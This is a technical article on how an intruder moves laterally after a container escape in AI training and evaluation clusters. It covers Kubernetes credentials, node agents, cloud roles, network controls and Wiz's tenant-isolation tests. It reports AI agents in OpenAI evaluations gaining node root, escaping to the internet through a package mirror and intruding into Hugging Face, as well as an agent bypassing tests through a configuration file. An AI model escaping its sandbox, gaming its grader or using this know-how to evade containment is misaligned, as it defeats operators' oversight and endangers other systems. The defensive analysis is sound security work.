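# Lateral movement after container escape in AI training and evaluation clusters

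## Containers, nodes and clusters: what root on a node means

Lateral movement means using access to one computer system to gain access to others. In the clusters where companies train and test AI models, it can begin inside a container, a set of restrictions that Linux places around a program and the files it needs. In a container escape, a program gets past those restrictions and gains access to the machine that hosts the container. How much harm follows depends on the passwords, keys and tokens on that machine, what each of them permits, and which other machines it can reach.

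Many of these clusters run on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers across a group of machines and keeps them running. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a node. The smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address. The administrator account on Linux is called "root". A program can be root inside its own container without controlling the node, so "node root" here means full administrative control of the node's operating system.

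### What the clusters run

AI training and evaluation clusters run code that AI models write as they work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that runs such attempts at Amazon. For a programming task, the model receives a bug report and a copy of a software project, then runs commands and edits files over many turns in a pod created for that task. When the model stops, the training program extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy in a second pod, runs the project's tests there and uses the results as the reward.

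In two weeks of October 2026, the Amazon service created 3.1 million of these pods for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run, and a later scale-up reached 11,858 pods at once. The pods ran on CPU nodes in the same cluster as the GPUs that trained the model. Other developers work in a similar way. The training system in *LEGO-RL* (2026) starts a fresh sandbox (an isolated environment for untrusted code) for every trial, on Kubernetes or other platforms, and the one in the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) supports tens of thousands of container sandboxes at once.

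Evaluations use much the same machinery as training, but to measure a model instead of improving it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has a platform named Hawk for running evaluations. By default, one set of evaluations on Hawk can run up to 500 sandboxes in parallel, according to METR's *Running Evaluations*. Before July 2026, OpenAI used a single research environment for both training and evaluation. The environment gave each run a container in which the model could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages.

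In most of these runs, nobody reads the code before it executes. Thousands of copies of the model run at once, each writing its next command after seeing the output of the last. For high-risk evaluations, METR advises having a person approve each action live. The code can't be reviewed before the run starts, because the purpose of the run is to find out what the model will write. Some evaluations call for attack code. OpenAI's ExploitGym, for example, measures whether a model can discover and exploit security flaws. Grading also executes the model's work, because the tests run on the software it has changed. Yan and colleagues mention an earlier agent that bypassed the tests using a test-configuration file, and their training program now excludes such files from the changes it grades.

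UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it builds sandboxes because an agent that can run arbitrary code could put critical systems at risk during the evaluation itself. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates this problem from the question of what a model intends. The surrounding system can block a manipulated model's actions, and without such controls even a well-aligned model can take a dangerous one. The things to protect are therefore those of ordinary computer security, namely files, processes, network access and any credentials the agent's code can reach.

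### One kernel, many containers

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but ordinary containers share the kernel of the node they run on, and their programs are processes on that node like any others. METR's *Isolation Levels* states the consequence: "Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it."

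Kernel features keep containers apart. Linux namespaces give each container a separate view of the system. A network namespace gives the pod its own network address, and a process namespace hides the processes of other containers. Linux also divides the powers of root into "capabilities", which an operator can withhold one by one, and a seccomp profile can block particular kinds of request to the kernel. A program called the container runtime, very often runc, sets up these restrictions when the container starts.

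By default, root inside a container has the same user ID as root on the node, and only the container's restrictions stop it from acting as root there. If a process running as root escapes its container, it has root privileges on the node, according to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*. A user namespace maps the container's root to an unprivileged account on the node, with a different range of accounts for each pod, so a process that escapes has few powers over the node or other pods. Several vulnerabilities of high or critical severity were not exploitable with this protection in place. The feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, but each pod has to opt in. It also relies on the shared kernel to maintain the mapping, so it offers little protection against code that has gained control of the kernel.

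Production clusters often omit some of these layers. Yan and colleagues report that model-written code at Amazon runs as root in runc containers, with no seccomp profile, no user namespace and a writable root filesystem. The containers are not privileged, and those with network guards cannot send raw network packets. One type of node has enough memory for 21 standard-size sandboxes, which all share one kernel. Yan and colleagues state that they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine.

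Code can escape a container in several ways. A kernel flaw can give a process powers that the container was supposed to withhold. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a kernel flaw that was already public to obtain node root. The container runtime can also be flawed. The "Leaky Vessels" vulnerability in runc, now patched, exposed the node's files to a specially made container. An operator may also have granted the container too much access from the start. A privileged pod has near-complete access to its host by design, so code inside one hardly needs a flaw to escape. Stronger sandboxes put a second kernel, or a program that imitates one, between the code and the node.

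A process with root on a node can bypass the isolation between containers there and read the other containers' files, memory and the settings of their running programs. It can also send network traffic as the node instead of as a pod. If the node is a virtual machine, root on it does not give control of the underlying physical computer or its other virtual machines, which are behind a further boundary.

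### From a submitted job to a running pod

Credentials end up on a node for ordinary reasons, most of which can be seen by following one evaluation on METR's platform. A researcher writes a file listing the tasks, agents and models, and submits it from a laptop. METR's Hawk service checks the researcher's login and requests a runner pod from the Kubernetes control plane, the programs that manage the cluster. The runner, which is the trusted half of the evaluation, calls the model, passes the model's commands to a sandbox and records what happens.

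A request to create a pod goes to the API server, the central service that handles every change to the cluster. The API server checks whether the requester has permission. A further set of checks, called admission control, can then reject the request, for example because the pod would be privileged. If the request passes, the API server records the new pod in etcd, the database that holds the cluster's state, and a scheduler assigns the pod to a node.

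On that node, an agent called the kubelet then starts the pod's containers through the runtime and reports to the API server. To do this, it needs its own credential, which identifies the node and was there before the evaluation began. Kubernetes restricts what a node may do with this credential, in principle to operations that concern the node's own pods.

The kubelet then fetches the container image, the packaged files from which a container starts. If the image comes from a private registry, the kubelet needs a password for that registry. Kubernetes stores passwords, keys and tokens in objects called Secrets. If an operator attaches a registry Secret to a service account, every pod that uses the account receives the Secret automatically.

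Every pod has a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person. By default, the kubelet also places a token for that account in the pod as a file, and programs in the pod can present the token to the API server. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* describes how the kubelet uses its own credential to request the token on the pod's behalf. Older versions of Kubernetes issued tokens that never expired. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes the current design, in which a token has a limited life, the kubelet renews it before it expires, and the API server stops accepting it soon after the pod is deleted. Expiry limits how long an intruder can use a token copied elsewhere, but it helps less while the intruder remains on the node and can read the renewed token from the same place.

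An evaluation may also need credentials for outside services. On Hawk, a researcher can declare a token for Hugging Face, for example, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the runner holds that token. When the runner starts, it installs the task's software from code repositories. It calls the model through a proxy, using a short-lived token instead of the model company's key. The runner creates the sandbox with UK AISI's Kubernetes plugin for evaluations, and this second pod goes through the same steps as the first.

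The sandbox pod contains much less than the runner. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, it has neither a key for calling models nor the address of the proxy. The runner sends commands to the sandbox and reads files from it through the API server (some more strongly isolated sandboxes use a direct connection), so the runner must have authority over sandbox pods. Amazon makes a similar division. Its sandboxes have no service account token, while the training program's account can create and delete pods in its part of the cluster.

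This division protects the runner's credentials from code that stays inside the sandbox. It protects them from an attacker with root on the node only if the runner is on a different machine. A node that hosts only sandboxes may hold little besides the kubelet's credential, some registry passwords and whatever credentials the cloud provider issues to the machine. If the scheduler has put a runner, a training program or a monitoring tool with wide permissions on the same node, the attacker gets their credentials too.

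### Secret stores and network peers

From the node, an intruder can target secret stores and network peers. Secret stores are valuable because they hold credentials for other systems. Network peers are the other machines and services that the node can connect to. Access to a store depends mainly on the authority of the credential the intruder presents, while access to a peer depends on network rules and the peer's own defences.

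The nearest secret store is the node itself. According to Kubernetes' *Secrets*, Kubernetes sends a Secret to a node only if a pod there needs it, keeps the copy in memory instead of on disk, and deletes it when the pod is deleted. Programs receive the contents as files or as environment variables, the named settings that a program inherits when it starts. An ordinary container cannot see another pod's Secrets, but a privileged container can access every Secret in use on the node. Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring company's research group, similarly concludes that an attacker with privileged access to the node can probably extract secrets from any container running there.

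All of the cluster's Secrets are stored in etcd, behind the API server, and are unencrypted by default. Encryption protects the stored copies but not the ones that the kubelet has delivered to nodes. An intruder who wants Secrets from elsewhere in the cluster needs a credential that the API server will accept, but it does not have to include permission to read Secrets. Anyone who may create a pod in a Kubernetes namespace (a named division of the cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces) can use that pod to read any Secret in the namespace. A service account that exists to start sandboxes, such as the one at Amazon, can therefore give an intruder more access than its stated permissions suggest, depending on which Secrets share its namespace.

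Many organisations keep their most important credentials outside Kubernetes in a secrets manager, a separate service that releases them to authorized identities. This keeps the credentials out of etcd but not always off the node, because the kubelet is commonly set up to fetch a credential from the secrets manager and mount it in a pod as files. Most cloud machines can also get temporary cloud credentials from an instance metadata service. The role that an administrator has assigned to the machine determines what those credentials permit, and a broad role may include access to the secrets manager.

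Network peers include other pods, databases, storage systems, the cluster's and cloud's management interfaces, and machines on connected private networks. Some require no credential. When Yan and colleagues checked earlier versions of the Amazon service, they found that an unrelated pod could run commands inside other jobs' sandboxes, because the small program that received commands there did not authenticate callers. Rules restricting outbound traffic from the sandboxes did not prevent this, because the connection was inbound. A pod with this access to a grading pod could have changed its files and therefore the model's reward. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox and accepts connections only from the training program's pods and the node.

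A package mirror is an internal server that supplies software packages to machines without internet access. Unlike most other machines on the network, it is meant to be used by sandboxes. OpenAI ran Artifactory as a package mirror so that its containers would not have to contact public package sites. Such a server accepts requests from untrusted code and may also be connected to the internet.

Network policies set which pods and addresses a pod may exchange traffic with, and can block most of its possible connections. On METR's platform, a sandbox cannot connect to other evaluations' pods, the main private network, the instance metadata service or, in some configurations, directly to the cloud's secrets manager. METR notes that the rules separating one evaluation's pods from another's are enforced on the sending side. This is enough to contain code inside a pod, but someone with root on the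 node controls the sending machine and may be able to change or bypass the rules. The remaining protections would be firewalls in the cloud network and authentication at the receiving service, which operate elsewhere.

The access an attacker gains from root on a node therefore depends partly on what the node's credentials permit. During the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model obtained a production node's temporary credentials. It could use them to read the records of that node and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for Secrets. Another agent in the same intrusion held a service account token from a compromised worker. With that token, it could read a credential for the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters, and it went on to obtain an administrator's view of a whole cluster.

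On 9 July 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's evaluations gained root on the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt, but the node could still reach the package mirror, and the agent used flaws in the mirror to get to the internet.

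## The credentials on a node and the limits placed on them

In early versions of Kubernetes, an intruder who controlled one node could often take over the whole cluster. As of version 1.6, released in 2017, every kubelet could read all the cluster's Secrets and modify every node and pod, according to a design proposal by Kubernetes developers. The kubelet's credential on one machine therefore gave access to passwords and keys for workloads on all the others. The developers proposed limiting each kubelet's access to what its own pods needed, so that an intruder could no longer use one node to take over the cluster.

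Kubernetes now largely follows that proposal. Most of the remaining danger comes from credentials the proposal doesn't cover, such as the tokens of other pods on the node and the cloud credentials that the machine can obtain.

### The kubelet's own credential

Two checks in the API server confine the kubelet's credential to its own node and the pods there. One of them, the node authorizer, decides what a kubelet may read. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet can read a Secret only if it relates to a pod on that kubelet's node. A similar limit now lets a kubelet read only the cluster's records of its own node and the pods on it. Kubernetes still classed this second limit as beta in version 1.32 and made it stable in version 1.34, in August 2025. The limit prevents an intruder from using one node's credential to list every pod and learn which machines run the most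 valuable workloads. The API server in Hugging Face's cluster refused such requests in July 2026.

NodeRestriction, an admission control check, lets a kubelet modify only its own node's record and the pods on that node. The kubelet can't remove the node's taints, which keep away pods that don't explicitly tolerate them, or add labels that Kubernetes reserves for administrators. The scheduler uses taints and labels to choose a node for each pod. If an attacker could change them freely on a compromised node, the scheduler could treat it as a machine meant for trusted work and send it pods with more valuable credentials.

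The node authorizer and NodeRestriction must both be active in the API server, and they work only if each kubelet's credential names its node. In some deployments the kubelets' usernames do not identify individual nodes. NodeRestriction then does not restrict their requests, and the node authorizer does not authorize them, so their access depends on the other permissions the operator has granted. An assessor therefore needs to check the kubelets' identities as well as the API server's settings.

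The kubelet has to deliver Secrets to the pods on its node, so neither check protects them from an attacker with root on the node. More Secrets become exposed over time because the scheduler keeps sending new pods to the node until someone takes it out of service.

### Tokens tied to a pod or a node

An attacker who steals a service account token from a node gets the permissions of that account, limited mainly by how long the token works and which services accept it.

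A pod's token is bound to the pod, meaning that it contains the pod's name and unique ID, so the API server can reject the token once the pod is deleted. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, such a token lasts an hour by default. Kubernetes has no separate way to cancel one, so a defender who suspects theft has to delete the pod. The token stops working at most 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time, even if the pod's record is still waiting for removal. An intruder who controls the kubelet therefore can't keep the token valid by preventing the pod from shutting down.

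Deleting one pod doesn't invalidate the tokens an intruder has taken from other pods on the same node. Since version 1.33, released in 2025, Kubernetes has offered stable support for tokens bound to a node rather than a pod. A node-bound token works until it expires or someone deletes the node's record or the service account. These tokens suit software that serves the whole machine, because removing the machine from the cluster also invalidates them.

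The API server can enforce these rules only for services that consult it. An outside service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a stolen token until it expires, even after the defender has deleted the pod. To reject tokens from deleted pods, the service has to submit each token to the API server for review.

Every token also names its audience, the service meant to accept it. NodeRestriction can stop a kubelet from requesting tokens for audiences that no pod on its node uses, unless an administrator has allowed them. This keeps an intruder from obtaining a token for, say, a cloud provider under a service account that a pod uses only inside the cluster.

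Pod tokens now also include the name and ID of the pod's node, but the API server doesn't verify this information when it accepts a token. It is meant for other services and investigators. In one example from Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, a service that can independently identify the machine calling it compares the result with the node in the token. In another, an administrator notices strange requests and uses the token's ID to find the audit log entry for its creation.

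Administrators can still manually create tokens that never expire and store them as Secrets, although Kubernetes advises against this. Since version 1.29, Kubernetes has invalidated old automatically generated tokens after a year without use and deleted them after a further year. This clean-up skips manually created tokens, so a forgotten one can remain valid for years.

Two changes in 2026 affect how a cluster issues credentials. The API server normally signs tokens with a private key, and anyone who copies that key can produce a valid token for any service account. Version 1.36, released in April, brought stable support for keeping the key in an external system, according to Kubernetes (2026). Version 1.37, released in August, brought stable support for pod certificates, which pods can use to prove their identity to other services. A controller issues and renews these certificates automatically,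 so operators have less reason to distribute long-lived private keys. Anyone with root on a node can still read the certificates and keys of the pods running there.

### Node agents with cluster-wide permissions

The kubelet's limits do not apply to the other system software on a node. Operators usually install networking, storage and monitoring tools as a DaemonSet, which runs a copy of the same pod on every node, all under one service account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out in *Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms* that Kubernetes has no built-in way to restrict each copy's permissions to its own node. A tool that needs to update its own node's record therefore gets permission to update every node's record. Anyone who gains root on one node can take the tool's token and use it across the cluster.

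Kubernetes grants permissions through roles, each of which lists the actions its holder may perform on particular kinds of object. Some permissions carry more authority than their names suggest. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who can list Secrets can also read their contents. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can run one under any service account there, and so gain the authority of the most powerful account. An intruder who can change nodes can influence the scheduler to place a pod with better credentials on a node the intruder already controls.

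Monitoring tools provide a recent example. Each kubelet has a network interface that supplies metrics and logs but can also run commands in the node's containers. A single permission, nodes/proxy, used to cover nearly all of these functions. In early 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton showed that even the apparently read-only form of this permission let its holder run code in any pod on the nodes the holder could reach. Helton counted 69 affected Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes applications). The Kubernetes project closed the report as intended behaviour, and its guidance now warns that the permission is not read-only. Requests sent directly to a kubelet also bypass the API server's audit log and admission control.

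The remedy is to grant narrower permissions for metrics, logs and similar data, which became stable in Kubernetes 1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026). They let a monitoring agent read metrics without being able to run commands. The older nodes/proxy permission still works, however, so upgrading protects a cluster only once someone replaces the old grants. According to zwindler (2026), in *nodes/proxy GET*, the official installation package for the storage system Rook-Ceph gave one service account both nodes/proxy and permission to read every Secret in the cluster. Those Secrets could include disk encryption keys and Rook-Ceph's administrator credentials.

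Version 1.36 also added a beta feature that narrows impersonation, which lets an account act under another identity. An account with the old permission could do anything that identity could do. Under the new scheme, the account needs one permission to assume the identity and another for each kind of action it takes under it. The Kubernetes project lists node agents among the software this is meant to restrict, but here too, existing grants of the old permission still work.

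### How common the broad permissions are

In February 2022, Unit 42 made the best-known survey of this problem, covering eight widely used products (Avrahami and Ben Hai, 2022, *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation*). Four were managed services or distributions of Kubernetes: Microsoft's AKS, Amazon's EKS, Google's GKE and Red Hat's OpenShift. The other four were the networking systems Antrea, Calico, Cilium and Weave Net.

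*Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (Palo Alto Networks, 2022) found that five of eight Kubernetes products (62.5%) installed a powerful agent on every node by default. GKE did so only with an optional networking mode. In half of the eight, one container escape was enough to take over the cluster. The sample is small, and a different result for one product would change either percentage by 12.5 points. But it included the managed services of the three largest cloud providers, so the defaults affected many clusters.

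These figures are out of date. Unit 42 reported in a follow-up article that all the platforms had dealt with the built-in routes from a node to administrator rights, though one platform did so through an optional add-on. The fixes are still useful as models. Cilium removed its agent's permission to delete pods, which the agent did not need. Google moved some tasks from the agent on each node to the control plane, so one powerful credential replaced many copies.

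Amazon's agent needed to update node records but didn't need to change taints, so Amazon added an admission check that blocked it from doing so. Microsoft's agent had to change taints, but only on its own node. Microsoft's admission check reads the pod's identity from the bound token, finds the node the pod is on and rejects changes to any other node. A role alone can't impose this restriction, because all copies of the agent share one account.

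Later surveys looked at the applications that operators add to a cluster. Yang and colleagues (2023) found that intruders could use these applications' excess permissions to extend their access from one node to the whole cluster, sometimes by combining the permissions of several applications. For *KubeKeeper*, Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis (2025) scanned the configuration files of 498 applications and found that 202 (41%) could request permissions that exposed Secrets directly or indirectly. In 170 the permissions gave direct access to Secrets, and in 159 they gave control over pods or the objects that create them. Of 65 applications used with the services of four large cloud providers, 33 could request permissions that exposed Secrets directly or indirectly.

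The scan assumed the worst-case configuration of each application, including options that are off by default, so 41% is not the share of clusters at risk. The count also doesn't show how many of the applications run on every node. The scan didn't repeat the 2022 test of platform defaults, so comparing the two percentages wouldn't show whether the problem has grown.

An intruder can sometimes exploit a pod's excess permissions without escaping the container. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that applications requested with those their code used. The tool examined 108 applications and found exploitable excess permissions in 106 pods across 50 of them, with a precision of 94.6%. According to the paper, control of one such pod could be enough to take over nodes or expose other pods' data.

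Rostamipoor and colleagues also propose a defence for cases where permissions are hard to remove. Their system encrypts each Secret when someone creates it and supplies the decryption key only to pods on an approved list. An agent with permission to read every Secret receives only encrypted text. Approved pods still decrypt their own Secrets, so an attacker with root on a node can read the Secrets that approved pods decrypt there. The system assumes that the control plane has not been compromised and that no application can rewrite the cluster's permissions.

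### Admission control and separate nodes

Roles determine who may create a pod, while admission control can check what the pod would be allowed to do. This check matters for an account like a training program's, which has to create thousands of sandboxes. The built-in PodSecurity check applies one of several standards to each namespace, and the stricter ones reject privileged pods. Under those standards, an intruder with the training program's token could still start sandboxes but could not use them to take over other nodes directly.

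The check depends on the namespace's labels, and anyone with permission to edit those labels may be able to choose a weaker standard. Administrators, and intruders who have acquired their rights, can usually delete custom admission policies too. Kubernetes (2026) describes a beta feature in version 1.37 that lets the API server load such policies from files on its own disk. Whatever API permissions someone holds, they can't remove these policies without access to the machine that runs the API server.

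An operator can reduce the number of Secrets on the nodes that run untrusted jobs by reserving a separate pool of nodes for those jobs. Roles and admission checks don't remove Secrets that are already on a node. A taint keeps ordinary pods off the reserved nodes, and a rule in each sandbox's description keeps the sandbox on them. Kubernetes also has admission checks, off by default, that apply such placement rules to a whole namespace so that the person or program submitting a job can't choose a trusted node.

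The pool's labels should come from the range reserved for administrators, because NodeRestriction prevents a compromised kubelet from changing those but does not protect every label an operator might create. Separate pools also cost money, because spare machines in one pool can't take work from the other. A stronger sandbox, such as a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel), makes code less likely to reach the node but does not change the node's credentials.

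### An example with 100 nodes

Suppose a cluster has 100 nodes with 30 pods on each, and every pod uses one Secret of its own, for a total of 3,000 Secrets. If the kubelet's limits work and no other credential on the node is unusually powerful, an intruder with root on one node gets 30 Secrets, or 1%.

If every node also runs a monitoring agent whose service account can read all Secrets, an attacker with root on any one of the 100 machines can read all 3,000 Secrets. Securing the other 99 nodes doesn't prevent this, because the API server accepts each request as authorized.

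If the powerful pod runs on only one node, an intruder who compromises a node at random has a 99% chance of getting 30 Secrets and a 1% chance of getting 3,000. The average is about 60, but the worst case is as bad as before, and an intruder who can try several nodes is more likely to reach the one with the powerful pod. Narrower roles also help. If the Secrets are divided equally among ten namespaces and the agent on every node can read Secrets in only one namespace, compromising a node exposes the 300 Secrets in that namespace and, on average, 27 others that belong to pods on the node.

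Suppose next that 1,200 of the pods are sandboxes for code written by AI models and the other 1,800 do trusted work. If the scheduler mixes them evenly, each node has 12 sandboxes and 18 trusted pods. If the operator separates them, the sandboxes fill 40 nodes and the trusted pods fill the other 60. The table gives the result of an escape from one sandbox.

| Arrangement | Secrets exposed | Secrets from trusted pods |
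|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed nodes, no powerful agent | 30 | 18 |
| Mixed nodes, powerful agent on every node | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Separate pools, no powerful agent | 30 | 0 |
| Separate pools, powerful agent on every node | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Separate pools, powerful agent on trusted nodes only | 30 | 0 |

Separation leaves the total at 30 but removes the trusted pods' Secrets from it. The benefit disappears if the agent runs in both pools with the same account. This is an easy mistake because operators usually want monitoring on the sandbox nodes as well. They can give the agent on those nodes a different account with fewer permissions. Rostamipoor and colleagues observe that an intruder can also defeat the separation with an account that is allowed to modify nodes or decide where pods run.

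The figure of 30 counts the Secrets on a node at one moment. If each sandbox lasts an hour and a new one with its own Secret replaces it, a compromised node that stays in service for a day handles 720 Secrets. Both numbers would be zero if the sandboxes needed no Secrets.

### Cloud roles and workload identity

The same arithmetic applies to cloud credentials. Any pod that can reach the instance metadata service can get the credentials of the machine's role. Suppose each of the 3,000 pods in the example also needs its own cloud storage folder. If the pods depend on the machine's role and can run on any node, that role has to cover all 3,000 folders. Root on one node then gives access to all of them, even if Kubernetes has protected its own Secrets perfectly.

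With workload identity, each pod has its own cloud role. An administrator configures the cloud provider to trust tokens from the cluster, and Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* lists this among the uses of a service account. The pod presents a token addressed to the provider and receives temporary credentials for the role linked to its service account. In the example, an intruder with root on the node could take the identities of its 30 pods and reach 30 folders. The node's own role could be reduced to what the node needs to operate.

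Workload identity complicates the response to token theft. A cloud provider that checks the cluster's tokens without consulting the API server can still accept a stolen token after a defender deletes the pod. Any cloud credentials the provider has already issued have their own expiry time. The defender may therefore have to revoke access at the cloud provider as well as in Kubernetes.

Many clusters also block pods from contacting the metadata service, as METR does for its sandboxes, so that code in an ordinary pod cannot use it to get credentials for the machine's role. If the node enforces the block, an intruder with root on the node can remove it or request credentials as the machine. A narrow role still limits the damage, because the cloud provider checks every request against the role's permissions.

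Blocking the metadata service can also break legitimate AI workloads. *Breached in 86 seconds* (2026), by the Microsoft researchers Avi Sharma and Diwas Sedai, describes inference pods, which run trained models for users, on Microsoft's Kubernetes service. These pods often need the metadata service to get their normal cloud identity, so a request from malicious code looks much like a routine one. Sharma and Sedai used activity records to reconstruct an attack in which a malicious software package entered an inference pod and identity credentials had left the cluster 86 seconds later. The attack involved neither a container escape nor a catalogued vulnerability.

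A single pod can hold a service account token that works inside the cluster, credentials for the build system and the stores of models and software, and a cloud identity that gives access to Microsoft's management interfaces. According to Sharma and Sedai, GPU nodes often run privileged containers because the hardware requires it, so an attacker who controls a container frequently controls the node as well. They also report that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive. Removing unused identities takes little effort and eliminates credentials that nobody was monitoring.

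Sharma and Sedai show that a pod in a well-configured cluster can hold all three kinds of credential, but they do not say how many clusters they examined or how often they found this. Their account concerns inference, though an evaluation runner can hold a similar mixture.

### Passwords in environment variables

A long-lived password in an environment variable has few of these protections. If it is for an outside database or code repository, an intruder with root on the node can copy it and use it from elsewhere. The password keeps working after the pod or node is deleted, until someone changes it at the service that accepts it.

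A running program keeps the old password until it restarts, so operators have a reason to postpone changing it, especially during a long training run. It is better to replace the password with a short-lived credential that the program requests when needed. If the outside service accepts only passwords, the operator can still give each workload its own password with the fewest possible permissions.

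A secrets manager can store and replace such passwords, but it protects them only if its access rules are narrow. A program that fetches credentials for every pod under a single identity is another over-privileged node agent, and an attacker with root on one node can use that identity to request all the credentials. If the program instead presents the identity of the pod it is serving, the secrets manager can release only that pod's credentials. Rostamipoor and colleagues similarly note that external services that manage encryption keys do not stop a workload from mounting Secrets and still depend on correct access settings.

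### Controls on the node and elsewhere

An intruder with root on a node can switch off any control that the node itself enforces, including container restrictions, network rules and security software. The API server, the cloud firewall and the secrets manager normally run elsewhere, so their controls remain. In a small cluster, the API server may share a machine with ordinary workloads, and root on that machine then also defeats the API server's checks.

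Some controls depend on both the node and the API server. When a monitoring tool contacts a kubelet, the kubelet typically asks the API server whether the tool has permission, then allows or refuses the request. An attacker with root on that node can make its kubelet ignore the answer. Kubelets on other nodes still enforce the API server's decisions, so giving the monitoring tool a narrow role still protects those nodes.

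| Credential or access | Authority | Control | Place of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubelet's credential | Secrets and records of the pods on its node | Node authorizer and NodeRestriction | API server |
| Pod's service account token | Everything its roles allow | Narrow roles; expiry; deletion of the pod | API server, and any outside service that consults it |
| Node agent's token | Sometimes every Secret, or new pods in any namespace | Narrow roles; admission control; a separate account for untrusted nodes | API server |
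| Machine's cloud credentials | Everything the machine's role allows | Narrow machine role; workload identity for pods | Cloud provider |
| Pod's access to the metadata service | The machine's cloud credentials | Network rule that blocks the service | Often the node, where root can remove it |
| Password in an environment variable | An outside service, until someone changes the password | Short-lived replacement; separate account for each workload | Outside service |
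| Identity for the secrets manager | The entries that its access rules name | Separate, narrow rules for each workload | Secrets manager |
| Network connection from the node | Any service that accepts it | Network policy; cloud firewall; authentication | Node for many network policies; cloud network for the firewall; receiving service for authentication |

Off-node controls can stop an intruder from exceeding a credential's authority, but they usually can't detect that the credential has been stolen. If a stolen token's role permits reading all 3,000 Secrets, the API server will return them. The unusual requests may later appear in audit logs, after the intruder has the Secrets.

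Cluster-admin rights are enough to rewrite roles and most admission policies, but not to change the cloud firewall or the secrets manager's rules, unless the cluster also holds cloud credentials that allow this. An operator can therefore use the cloud's controls as a second limit in case the cluster's own controls fail.

A cloud firewall is often less precise than a network policy, because it may identify traffic only by node address, not by pod. On a mixed node it has to allow every connection that any of the pods might need. With a separate pool, the operator can let the sandbox nodes reach the API server, the image registry and perhaps a package mirror, and block everything else. An intruder with root on a sandbox node can't remove that firewall rule, but can still attack the services it allows.

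## Tests of tenant isolation on commercial AI platforms, 2024 and 2025

Commercial AI platforms run code from many customers on shared clusters. Each customer is a tenant, and tenant isolation means keeping one tenant's code away from another's data. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published tests of the platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Its researchers ran their own code on each platform, as a customer would, and found a way to reach other customers' data. They reported each finding to the platform's operator before publishing.

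The companies have since fixed these flaws, but the findings are still useful because none of the 2024 tests required root access on the node. The researchers broke tenant isolation using credentials and network peers that an ordinary pod could reach. Wiz presented further tests in 2025 that began with a container escape.

### Hugging Face: a node's identity without control of the node

Hugging Face let people try models on its website through its Inference API, and any user could upload a model. Many models were in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads the file. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but still ran them. Wiz put its own code in a private model and uploaded it, and the code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

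Isolation failed between the pod and the node's cloud identity, because the pod could contact the instance metadata service and get the credentials of the node's role. On Amazon's service, a node also uses that role to identify itself to the cluster, so Wiz could obtain a Kubernetes token with a node's permissions. It used the token to list all the pods in the cluster and read Secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have used the Secrets to move through the cluster and perhaps reach other customers' data.

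Wiz's introduction mentions "container escape techniques", but the steps it describes gave Wiz the node's identity, not control of the node's operating system. A stronger container would not have helped much, because the metadata service was answering an ordinary network request. Wiz recommended a setting that stops the service's replies from reaching the node's pods. That would have worked here because Wiz's code never left its pod.

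Wiz also tested Spaces, where customers host AI applications. Hugging Face builds a container image from each customer's instructions and runs it. Wiz found the running application well isolated, but the build took place in a different environment, which could connect to an internal image registry shared with other customers. Anyone who could connect to the registry could download and overwrite every image in it, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application without access to that customer's pod. Wiz recommended that internal registries require authentication and limit who can connect.

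Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and tightened the separation between the areas where models run and the rest of its systems. It also adopted Wiz's products for finding vulnerabilities and checking cloud settings. It continued to accept pickle files because many users relied on them, but promoted Safetensors as a safer replacement.

### Replicate: a trusted program on the same network

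Replicate runs models for its customers, who can upload a container with a model inside. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers had root inside their container but no easy way to reach the node, because the pod was not privileged. The pod had no service account token either, so they could not use the API server.

Replicate had tried to separate trusted code from untrusted code. The model ran in one container and took its instructions from a program called director, which ran in another container and was allowed to communicate with the rest of Replicate. Both containers were in the same pod, so they shared a network. METR's platform, by contrast, keeps trusted and untrusted code in separate pods.

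Director was logged in to a central queue that held customers' requests and results, and its connection was unencrypted. The model's container had network privileges that let it read this traffic and add to it, so Wiz didn't need the queue's password. Wiz planned to demonstrate the attack with a request from a second account of its own. It received a prompt and the model's answer, and could also change the answer.

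Replicate knew that it had to encrypt this traffic, according to its own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. It thought that network isolation gave it time to do so, but had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after Wiz suggested it, Replicate removed the network privileges from all model containers. Since 20 February it has encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. Either change alone would have blocked the attack, which needed both the privileges and the unencrypted connection. Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw, though someone who only listened to the traffic might have left little evidence.

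### SAP AI Core: an internal network without logins

Businesses use SAP AI Core to train and run models. They store credentials for their own cloud accounts and databases there so that training jobs can fetch data. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers used an ordinary account with basic permissions to get other customers' credentials.

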